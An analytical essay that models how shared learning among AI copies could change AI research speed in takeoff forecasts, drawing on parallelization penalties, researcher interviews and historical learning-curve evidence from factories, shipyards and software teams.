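Davidson and Houlden's later Forethought report, with its 30 AI systems for every human researcher, does apply a penalty to the initial speed-up. It also converts improvements in AI quality into extra parallel workers, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* criticises as much less natural than measuring research taste. The conversion needs care if copies learn from each other. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, sharing that doubled what every researcher achieved would be equivalent to quadrupling the number of researchers. Counting it as a doubling of the workforce and then applying the penalty would give a gain of only 1.4 times.

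### What the penalty includes

A single exponent represents several problems that come with a large workforce, and these problems would not all change in the same way if the workers were copies of the same AI.

Duplicated work is one reason that doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of discovery. Trammell points out that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many goods, but two research teams might make the same discovery, and the second discovery is mostly worthless. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because their biases are correlated, but a shared record of what each copy is trying could prevent much of it. The penalty from duplication could therefore be harsher or milder for AI than for people, depending on how well the copies coordinate.

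Communication takes up more of people's time as a group grows. A thousand researchers form 499,500 possible pairs, and managers spend much of their effort keeping most of those pairs from needing to talk. AI copies should lose less time to communication, since they can read each other's logs and need no onboarding, but no copy can fit a million logs in its context.

The clearest difference between human recruits and AI copies is in average quality. A company that hires ten times as many researchers will probably have to accept some who are less able, whereas every copy of a model is equally able. Suppose tenfold hiring multiplies output by 3.2, which implies a $\lambda$ of 0.5, and the new recruits lower average skill by 20%. Without that loss of skill, output would quadruple, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.6. This correction doesn't depend on shared learning. It applies only if the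 original $\lambda$ came from data that included the weaker recruits, and a model that accounts for researchers' quality separately may already include it.

Some research has to happen in order because the next experiment often depends on the results of the last. This part of the penalty should change least when AI copies replace people.

So $\lambda$ is probably somewhat higher for copies than for people, mainly because quality doesn't fall and copies can communicate more easily. This isn't conclusive, since copies that think alike could duplicate enough work to cancel those gains. The reader who wrote out the equations suggested that AI researchers might coordinate better and so reduce the penalties on labour and computing power, but wasn't sure this would differ from improving their research taste. An AI Futures author agreed that "ideally there would at least be different penalties" for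 AI and human labour.

### The dispute over its size

Forecasters disagree about $\lambda$ even for people. In an online discussion, one of them proposed a median of about 0.4, conceding that there is little evidence to pin it down, and added that Tamay Besiroglu thought some evidence pointed to values as low as 0.2. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this looked really implausible. With $\lambda$ at 0.4,

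$$1{,}000^{0.4} \approx 16$$

so a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would achieve only as much as one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. At 0.2, they would be worth one researcher at 4 times normal speed.

Greenblatt rejected an exponent of 0.4 for some purposes but found it fairly reasonable for going from 100 researchers to 1,000, where it is equivalent to speeding up the original hundred 2.5 times. His own median was about 0.55 for the changes in staff numbers that matter in practice. These judgements are compatible if the penalty for adding researchers gets worse as a group grows. The second researcher on a project may nearly double its output, while the thousandth adds very little. A single exponent fitted to large companies would then produce absurd results for small teams.

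This makes it risky to extrapolate the exponent to larger workforces, as a takeoff model must. If AI increased the research workforce a thousandfold, effective labour would rise 16-fold with $\lambda$ at 0.4 and 45-fold at 0.55. Nobody has seen a research organisation of that size, let alone one staffed by copies. If the penalty keeps getting worse as numbers grow, even 0.4 could be too high.

Greenblatt also suspected that he and the other forecaster were discussing different quantities. He meant only how much less useful parallel labour is than faster labour, while the other forecaster's figure seemed to include shortages of computing power. The AI Futures Model already limits research through experiment compute, so using the broader $\lambda$ in it would count the compute shortage twice.

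*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The reader who wrote out the equations noted that the estimates behind the formula for experiments were all about human researchers, who were asked to imagine having ten times as much computing power or unlimited labour. It would be reasonable to replace a guess about people with a slightly higher guess about copies, but that would not measure shared learning.

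### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

Forecasters have also approached the question with a thought experiment about imaginary AI companies. In a simple version, NormalCorp has a year to do research and SlowCorp has a week, but SlowCorp has about fifty times as many chips, so both get the same total amount of computing. SlowCorp would probably make less progress, because its researchers would barely have time to understand one set of results before they had to plan their last experiments. This suggests that progress depends on more than computing power, since otherwise the two companies would make equal progress.

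AutomatedCorp has a year and the same chips as NormalCorp, but its AI staff think fifty times as fast as people. If having too little time to think would cripple SlowCorp, having fifty times as much as NormalCorp should help AutomatedCorp a good deal. The comparison is useful because people can more easily imagine a rushed company than a superhumanly fast one.

The AI Futures equations give a rough estimate of both effects. With the exponents above, equally large staffs and the same assumed ceiling of 20, SlowCorp would run about 9% as many experiments as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 3.3 times as many. AutomatedCorp gains less than SlowCorp loses because it soon runs short of chips. Also giving it fifty times as many staff would raise the figure only to 5. If its original staff all had the taste of a top human researcher instead, their work would be worth about 12 times NormalCorp's,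 assuming NormalCorp's researchers had median ability.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed ceiling and ignore experiments that take a fixed time to run, but their ranking is still informative. In a model of this kind, sharing that only kept copies from interfering with each other's work would speed up research modestly, because computing power soon becomes the limit. Sharing that taught all the copies to choose better experiments could speed it up much more.

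### Whether shared learning is "unmodeled"

The AI Futures Model assumes that copies of an AI perfectly share whatever the developer trains into its weights. When a new AI has better research taste, every copy has it immediately, without using extra resources. But the model doesn't include copies improving by learning from their own experience. In the model, doubling the number of copies leads to more code and more experiments, and the resulting software eventually produces a better AI, but it doesn't give the copies twice as much experience to learn from.

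The forecasts probably already include some of that experience. Lifland notes an implicit assumption in the model that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Records of copies at work are a kind of data, so the historical trend already reflects any training on them. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would probably lengthen the timelines a little, because useful data could run short.

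Kokotajlo comes closest to discussing shared learning directly, but he does so when explaining his personal views, not as part of the model. He lists weak continual learning and poor data efficiency as two plausible limits on current AI, and suggests that learning "from the whole fleet of deployed agents" might make up for the poor data efficiency. This is a reason to think that AI could automate research despite learning inefficiently, but it doesn't imply that research would then go faster than the model predicts, because the forecast already assumes that AI will become good enough to do the work.

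The authors mostly list other factors as missing. They say they don't model the automation of chip design and production, or of the wider economy, and Lifland adds that AI researchers might switch to projects that need fewer chips. All of these would speed up takeoff. Brendan Halstead adjusted in the opposite direction by giving a quarter of his simulations a minimum takeoff length of six months, to allow for sequential steps that the equations might have missed.

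The term "unmodeled" is therefore accurate for learning that depends on how many copies are working and reaches them between training runs. It is misleading for the skills that copies share from the start, which all of these models assume, and for lessons that developers already train into new versions.

The AI Futures Model's forecasts have recently turned out to be too slow, so it may seem to have left out something of this kind. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speedup below 4%.

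A takeoff model can predict progress that is too slow for many reasons, and this result doesn't show that shared learning is one of them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. To credit shared learning instead, someone would need to compare equally capable copies with the same chips and show that those which pooled what they learned made faster progress.

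## Adding shared learning to a takeoff model

Shared learning could change the AI Futures equations in three places. In these equations, labour (after a parallelization penalty) and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company runs, and research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. If copies coordinate better than people do, the penalty should be milder. If starting from the same weights and notes lets every copy get more done, effective labour should rise once, when AI replaces the human staff. And if copies learn from one another's experiments, their taste should improve as their pooled experience grows.

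### A thousand times the labour

Suppose a company's labour grows 1,000-fold while its experiment compute stays the same. Relative to where it started, the number of experiments it runs is

$$X = \left(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,1{,}000^{\lambda\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -0.155$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. With an illustrative weight of 0.7 and the usual penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives

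$$X = \left(0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.586\right)^{-6.45} \approx 2.4$$

A thousand times as much labour therefore produces only 2.4 times as many experiments. A milder penalty of 0.7 would raise that to 3.0, and no penalty would raise it to 4.1. Unlimited labour could raise it to at most about 10 ($0.7^{1/\rho}$).

The speedup from unlimited labour depends heavily on the weight. The modellers' range of 2 to 201 times corresponds to weights from 0.90 down to 0.44, and the ceiling of 20 times used for SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp requires a weight of about 0.63.

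| Ceiling with unlimited labour | Weight on compute | Experiments at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.7 | With no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 201 | 0.44 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 19.4 |

Removing the penalty completely would only about double the number of experiments, unless the ceiling is near the top of the range. Copies are also unlikely to remove it completely. If better communication and constant quality raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the company in the example would run 2.7 times as many experiments as before, instead of 2.4 times.

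A weight of 0.7 may understate the importance of labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. In the example, the first change would cut the number of experiments by only 31%, and the second by 54%. Either the true ceiling is higher than 10, or losing most of the researchers would slow progress mainly by lowering taste.

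These formulas also become unreliable when the mix of labour and chips is very different from the one modellers fitted them to. One critic imagines an AI company whose only employee is a slow thinker called Bob. A forecaster there could use a similar formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up Bob's work only about fourfold, yet real AI companies already progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The formula is no more reliable when chips are unlimited. With a weight of 0.7, it implies that a company with its present staff and unlimited chips would run about 2,400 times as many experiments.

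In most cases, a one-time rise in effective labour adds even less than making the penalty milder. If sharing weights and notes lets each copy get twice as much done, a modeller could enter this as twice as many workers. The penalty then applies, and the number of experiments rises by 7%. If the modeller treats every copy as working twice as fast, the rise is 14%. If each copy got ten times as much done, the rises would be 24% and 49%, respectively.

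With a thousandfold workforce, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 has about the same effect as making every copy twice as fast, because $1{,}000^{0.1}$ is almost exactly 2. The effect of raising $\lambda$ grows with the workforce, while the effect of a one-time doubling in speed stays the same. With a million times the original labour, raising $\lambda$ would equal a fourfold increase in every copy's speed.

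More chips would have a larger effect than either. If the company in the example also had ten times as much experiment compute, it would run 7.6 times as many experiments as at the start, even with the full penalty.

### Taste and pooled experience

Doubling taste doubles research output, because taste multiplies the number of experiments. The company in the example would go from 2.4 times its original output to 4.7, which is more than it would gain from removing the parallelization penalty. This makes taste the most promising place to look for a missing accelerant, but the equations would need a new term to link taste to what copies have learned. A simple version is

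$$T = T_E\,K^{\theta}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = pX - dK$$

Here $T_E$ is the taste that a model gets from training, and $K$ is the stock of useful lessons that copies can draw on, set to 1 at the start. Each experiment adds $p$ lessons to the stock, and a share $d$ of the stock goes out of date in each period. The exponent $\theta$ says how much taste improves as lessons accumulate. If experiments continue at a steady rate, the stock settles at $pX/d$, and research output becomes

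$$R = T_E\left(\frac{p}{d}\right)^{\theta} X^{1+\theta}$$

With $\theta$ at 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, running 2.4 times as many experiments would eventually raise output 3.0 times.

Better sharing raises $p$, the number of useful lessons that each experiment adds to the common stock. If copies passed on three times as many lessons as human researchers do, taste would rise by 39% and then stay there. So even in a model that includes pooled experience, better sharing gives a one-time gain in taste. Further growth from pooled experience requires sharing to keep improving or more experiments.

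The stock of experimental results also grows much more slowly than the number of copies. In the example, the company has a thousand times the labour but only 2.4 times the experiments, or about 420 times as much labour per experiment. The copies can discuss each result at great length, but they have few additional results to discuss. They also learn from work that needs little experiment compute, such as writing and debugging code, and that experience could grow a thousandfold. But most of those lessons would improve their coding, and extra coding labour adds little when chips are scarce.

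Faster progress could also make lessons obsolete sooner. If $d$ doubled because research moved into unfamiliar territory twice as fast, the stock would halve and taste would fall by 19%.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the extreme case of the compute limit, in which algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, not on research labour. A milder penalty or a jump in labour would then have no effect. Shared learning could speed up progress only by getting more out of each unit of compute.

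### Gains that happen once and gains that grow

A forecaster needs to know whether shared learning would make progress faster, and also whether it would make progress keep accelerating. The equation for software efficiency separates the two. Suppose research effort rises with software efficiency $S$ according to $R = kS^m$, where $m$ measures how strongly better software feeds back into research. The growth rate of software is then

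$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\,m-\beta}$$

As software improves, its growth rate rises if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and falls if $m$ is smaller. The constant $k$ doesn't affect which of these happens. Doubling $k$ halves the length of every step but leaves the order and relative length of the steps unchanged.

For example, suppose successive doublings of software efficiency would take 6 months, 7.2 months and 8.6 months, each 20% longer than the last. A one-time doubling of research output halves these times to 3, 3.6 and 4.3 months. This saves a lot of time, but each doubling still takes 20% longer than the one before.

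Now suppose that the gain from shared learning grows with progress, so that $k$ becomes $k_0S^{\sigma}$. The growth rate is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k_0\,S^{\,m+\sigma-\beta}$$

and a large enough $\sigma$ can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. In the same example, if the gain from sharing grew by 30% with each doubling of software efficiency, each doubling would take about 8% less time than the last, since 1.2 divided by 1.3 is 0.92. If it grew by only 10%, each doubling would still take longer than the one before.

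METR estimated that recent progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before. If it stayed at that speed, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration instead compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The milder penalty is harder to classify because it isn't a constant multiplier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works through the standard case, in which AI supplies all the research labour and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency. In that case $m$ equals $\lambda$, so progress accelerates whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.55, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

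This depends on labour being the only input to research. If experiment compute is fixed, extra labour helps less as the workforce grows, whatever the penalty. After a thousandfold increase in labour, doubling it again adds 7% to the number of experiments with the usual penalty and 9% with none. After a millionfold increase, another doubling adds less than 5% with the usual penalty. A milder penalty can therefore help progress accelerate for a while, but the acceleration can't last without more chips or better taste.

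Ord also gives an example that comes close to shared learning. Suppose that each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because each benefits slightly from what the others discover. If $A$ is the number of AI researchers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\log A$$

Going from a thousand researchers to a million would double the growth rate, since the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. This growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike growth in the usual equations when progress accelerates. Ord adds that researchers getting in each other's way, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily cancel such a weak effect.

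The length of each round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, matters too. He proves that progress can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In a scenario he takes from an early model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, then one year to double it again, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no round could take less than a month, the times would stop shrinking after a few doublings. Growth could still be very fast, since each round might bring a bigger improvement than the last. Written notes would shorten the wait for information in each round, but not the wait for a training run to finish.

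Sharing might let AI do more kinds of tasks as well as work faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which is how much AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. A shared note about a common error would improve efficiency, while pooled practice at a task that only people could do before would improve capability. The worked example leaves out gains in capability because it assumes that AI can already do everything the staff did. Those gains could matter while people are still doing the last few tasks, because those tasks delay the rest of the work.

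### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

The ceiling of 10 in the example comes from a shortage of chips, so a company can raise it by buying more chips. Trammell argues that research also has a ceiling that more researchers and equipment can't raise. He imagines a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard equations, by contrast, imply that a large enough team could double productivity in that time.

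Trammell's remedy is to add what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. His examples are a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a factory in parallel, and Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together, limits the research. In its simplest form,

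$$L_{\text{effective}} = \min(L, P)$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour and $P$ is how much of it can work productively at once. Better technology raises $P$, but developing that technology is itself research and runs into the same limits.

What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast $P$ grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as effective research inputs, the conventional result holds, and progress accelerates whenever the conventional equations predict that it will.
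- If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology that the research is improving, progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been the main limit. If so, history provides little evidence about where the ceiling is, because research has rarely reached it. His argument also weakens a common test for an intelligence explosion, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them. Failing the test would still count against an explosion, but passing it would no longer be enough to predict one, because the ceiling might rise too slowly.

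The one-time jump that Trammell expects when copies replace people would raise this ceiling but not remove it. Suppose the jump raised the ceiling tenfold, and the number of AI researchers then doubled each time software efficiency doubled. If nothing else raised the ceiling, the added researchers would use up the extra room after 3.3 doublings.

In the worked example, a tenfold jump in the ceiling would make only a modest difference. If the company could use just 100 times its original labour at once, it would run 1.8 times as many experiments as before, and the jump would raise that back to 2.4 times. The jump would matter more if chips were plentiful, because coordination would then be the main limit.

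Trammell's account includes shared learning in two ways. He lists learning from one another's results among the things a million AI researchers would have to do to be useful together, so better ways of sharing would raise $P$. He also says each instance could develop better research taste much faster than people can, which would add speed regardless of the number of researchers. His ceiling therefore doesn't rule out the gain from taste. A reader who summarized the work expects memory and continual learning to eventually solve most of the coordination problem, leaving the sequence of experiments as the main limit. That seems plausible for copies that can absorb each other's results quickly, but some of the ceiling would remain even on this view. Only technological advances such as faster chips could shorten the sequence of experiments.

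Trammell makes a strong case that a ceiling exists but doesn't estimate how high it is. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast it moves. His underlying paper also proposes studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT's training. If the improvements work independently, many teams could have found them at the same time. But if each works only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and having more researchers wouldn't have helped much.

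### How many experiments could pooled lessons save?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviews covered much the same scenario as Davidson and Houlden's, with 30 AI copies per employee, each 30 times as fast. In the scenario, experiment compute kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies had separate chips to run on. Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on progress. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

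They estimated that overall progress would be about 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now, but stressed their uncertainty. They also estimated how much faster experimental work would go without certain kinds of waste.

| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times for 3 years' progress, 2 to 2.5 for 10 years' | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
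| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times for 3 years' progress, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 years' | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 times for 3 years' progress, 5 to 10 for 10 years' | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

The equations produce an estimate close to that of the more cautious researchers. If the penalty applies to the 30 copies but not to their speed, and the weight on compute is again 0.7, the company would run 3.2 times as many experiments. For research to go 10 or 20 times faster, each experiment would also have to be several times more valuable. The five therefore disagree largely about how wasteful today's experiments are, which also determines how much pooled lessons could save.

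Pooling is most likely to help with bugs, a term some of the researchers used broadly to include cases where a team misunderstands a question, runs an experiment and realizes only from the results that the question was misguided. If one copy recorded such a mistake, the others could avoid using chips to repeat it. One researcher expected AI copies to log every experiment, why they ran it and what they learned. Another suggested that AI systems could read the whole research literature and quickly exchange ideas across the research community. A researcher who expected large gains from better organisation mentioned that employees who share weights might coordinate in ways that people can't.

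One researcher was much more sceptical, arguing that past experiments give limited guidance about what to try next, that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get. Another researcher noted that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones, which makes some pooled lessons less useful. After a thousand recorded failures at small scale, every copy might abandon an idea that would have worked in a large model. Large experiments, which use the most chips, already waste little compute on coding errors, because teams usually find the errors in smaller runs.

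A simple formula shows how much waste there would have to be. If pooled lessons let copies skip a share $w$ of experiments that would have taught them nothing new, and use the chips for equally promising alternatives, the average value of an experiment rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

Skipping a fifth of today's experiments would raise research output by 25%. Skipping half would double it, and a fivefold gain would require skipping four-fifths. The savings have to come from lessons that copies don't already get from training or the company's existing records. If pooling instead made each experiment use half as many chips, output in the worked example would rise by only 43%, because the equations give diminishing returns to compute.

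Most of the savings in the interviews don't depend on pooling. Researchers with 30 times as long to think would write fewer bugs and design better experiments even if each worked alone. The estimates in the table are therefore generous upper limits on what shared learning would add in this scenario. They also come from a small group of the interviewers' professional contacts, who probably expected faster progress than most. These researchers gave their estimates in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, so they had little experience working with anything like the copies in the scenario.

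Even if pooled lessons saved few experiments, the compute available for experiments could still grow. One of the five expected the company to use its abundant labour to acquire more chips, partly by having AI agents earn money elsewhere. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a similar effect, in which higher economic output pays for more research and progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In a model like theirs, a one-time gain from shared learning could bring forward the income that pays for more chips, though the feedback from that income would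 account for most of the resulting growth.

### Counting the same learning twice

Adding these gains to an existing forecast could count some of them twice, because the historical trends already reflect past training on data from many copies.

Suppose that such pooled data produced a fifth of past software progress, and that better sharing will triple its contribution. Progress would then be

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

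times as fast. A forecaster who multiplied the whole trend by three would be adding five times too much. Nobody needs to know the exact share to avoid the worst of this error, but any multiplier for shared learning should apply only to the part of progress that sharing affects, and only to the extent that sharing improves on past practice.

The same problem arises with taste, because forecasters estimate how fast AI taste improves by comparing successive models, and each new model may already have learned from the work of earlier copies. In the equation with the stock of lessons, $T_E$ would include everything that reached the weights before release, and $K$ would cover only what copies learn afterwards. If a lesson normally takes four months to get into the next model, sharing it immediately lets every copy use it four months sooner.

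The value of that lead depends on how fast useful lessons accumulate. If the stock of lessons doubles every year, a four-month lead means 26% more lessons, which raises taste by only 7% when $\theta$ is 0.3. If the stock doubled every month, copies that shared immediately would have 16 times as many lessons and 2.3 times the taste. This is one way the gain from sharing could grow as progress speeds up, but the gain would stop growing once developers also released new models more often.

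A modeller could also count some gains twice within the same equations. When a shared log prevents two copies from running the same experiment, the modeller could represent the benefit as a smaller parallelization penalty or as better taste, since the copies now learn more per experiment on average. Either choice is defensible, but using both would overstate the benefit.

Forecasts based on historical ratios could already overstate the effect of shared learning. For example, Forethought's comparison measures research effort by the number of human researchers. If some of the improvement in software came from training on the work of a rapidly growing number of AI copies, that improvement is attributed to the researchers in this comparison, and the returns to research effort look higher than they are. Part of the past growth in copies came from buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips,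 the number of copies could grow only as each needed less computing power, and pooled experience might grow more slowly than it has in the past.

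## What passing on knowledge costs human research organisations

Human research groups spend time teaching newcomers, explaining results to each other and sometimes repeating each other's work. An AI company that replaced its staff with copies of an AI could save much of that time. The best measurements of these losses come from factories and software projects, where output is easier to count than in a laboratory.

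### How much experience a factory keeps

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft factories needed less labour per plane as they built more planes. His estimates became known as the 20 percent learning curve, because each doubling of total output reduced the labour per plane by about a fifth. Economists usually write the relationship as

$$h = a\,Q^{-b}$$

where $h$ is the hours of work that one plane takes, $Q$ is the factory's accumulated experience, and $b$ measures how quickly the factory learns.

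Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied this to the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The curve fits the first five years well. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Then the hours began to rise again, which can't happen if experience only accumulates. Benkard attributes the rise to the factory losing experience. Orders were erratic, so output ranged from 4 planes a year to 42, and Lockheed often couldn't rehire the people it had laid off. Union seniority rules made this worse, because filling one vacancy could move up to ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Benkard estimates that the factory kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. With his estimate of $b$, about 0.63, a year without production would make the next plane take about 36% more labour.

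Estimates for wartime shipyards vary much more. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, and concluded that the yards lost experience very quickly. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes their rate as 15% to 25% a month, which would leave the yards only 3% to 14% of their experience after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found that the rate was far lower and "may well be zero".

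Some of the apparent learning also had causes other than experience. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as quality fell. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, measured quality by how likely a ship was to develop serious fractures. A researcher who fitted a learning curve to output alone would wrongly attribute the effects of added equipment and lower quality to experience.

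*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) examines where a factory's knowledge is held. It uses records of several hundred assembly operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars, from a plant that had just redesigned both its car and its production line. The first cars had about 70 defects each, and the rate fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of workers who had spent one week watching the first. Almost immediately, the new shift made fewer errors than the experienced one. Absences among trained workers also had little effect on defects. Most of what the plant had learned was evidently in its equipment and procedures, so copying its best workers would have helped little.

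Benkard thinks Lockheed's experience was mostly in its workers, who might spend four weeks on a single assembly. AI laboratories probably hold knowledge both in their staff and in their code. Training code and automated tests preserve many lessons when staff leave, but a researcher's skill at choosing experiments is lost to the laboratory. Copying would help mainly with the knowledge that individual researchers hold.

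### Passing lessons between workplaces

The 1990 shipyard study also tested whether yards learned from each other. Yards that opened later were more productive at the start than the early ones had been, so some knowledge carried over. Once a yard was running, though, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned.

Thornton and Thompson (2001) used a new dataset in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that learning from other shipyards was a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than a yard's own experience, even though little knowledge spilled over from any one yard to another. Small spillovers can add up when there are many yards. Suppose there are 20 yards of equal size, and each learns a tenth as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one it builds itself. Each yard then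 learns 1.9 times as much from the other 19 combined as from its own work. A large population of AI copies could benefit in the same way, even if lessons lost most of their value in transfer.

Lessons may not be useful elsewhere even when they are written down. Restaurant chains, for example, have head offices that turn experience into manuals and standard procedures. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience* found that pizza restaurants in Texas were less likely to fail if their owner or chain had experience nearby, but experience from farther away didn't help. Perhaps the useful lessons were about local customers and suppliers, in which case better manuals would not have helped.

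Knowledge also transfers imperfectly between similar products. Lockheed's L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage than the original model, two fewer doors and a different galley. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the production tasks were the same, and that the first L-1011-500 took about 25% more labour than another plane of the original type would have. At the car plant, introducing a new variant increased errors on the variants already in production. AI researchers change what they work on much more often than aircraft factories do, so their lessons may transfer less well than Lockheed's, even if copies can share them easily.

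### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly. Jones found signs of both in patent data, with inventors making their first invention at a later age, working in narrower fields and working more in teams. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and narrower expertise means that more problems need several people, who must spend time explaining things to each other.

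An AI company can train one model in many fields and copy it, so it doesn't have to repeat the training for every researcher. Unlike the other benefits of copying, this one would grow over time, because human researchers have more and more to learn. It could also affect whether progress accelerates. If ideas have become harder to find partly because people need more education to find them, then estimating the takeoff models' $\beta$ from human research gives a value that is too high for AI.

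The correction is probably small. Inventors' ages and specialisms change over decades, and the software trends that forecasters use cover a much shorter period. Patents also don't record what inventors were doing before their first invention, which might come later for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn, such as changes in hiring. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* suggests other reasons why more research spending hasn't produced faster progress. Ideas may face growing barriers to becoming products, or badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the money, and copying researchers would not fix either problem.

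### Brooks's law and the size of software teams

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, concluded in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". One reason, according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, is that new people have to learn about the project before they can contribute. Another is communication. According to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, $N$, but the effort of coordinating them grows with $N^2$.

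A small calculation shows how severe the second problem could be. If each person spends a share $c$ of the day dealing with each colleague, a team gets through as much work as

$$N\left[1 - c\,(N-1)\right]$$

people working without interruption. When $c$ is 1%, output peaks at about 50 people, who do the work of 25 or 26. A team of 101 would do nothing but talk.

Real teams avoid this by limiting who deals with whom. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) analysed 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. In small teams, each developer edits the code of more colleagues as the team grows, but the number of colleagues levels off once the team has about 50 members. Average output per developer still fell as teams grew, by 22% to 30% for each doubling in size among teams with similar patterns of collaboration.

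A team of twice the size therefore produced 1.4 to 1.56 times as much, which implies a parallelization penalty $\lambda$ between 0.49 and 0.64. The AI Futures Model's value of about 0.5 and Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55 are both in this range. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, given how little evidence forecasters had for $\lambda$, but the study measured changes to code rather than discoveries. It also counted everyone who had contributed code within a 42-week period. If large projects attract more people who make one small change and leave, average output per person would fall even if nobody lost time to coordination.

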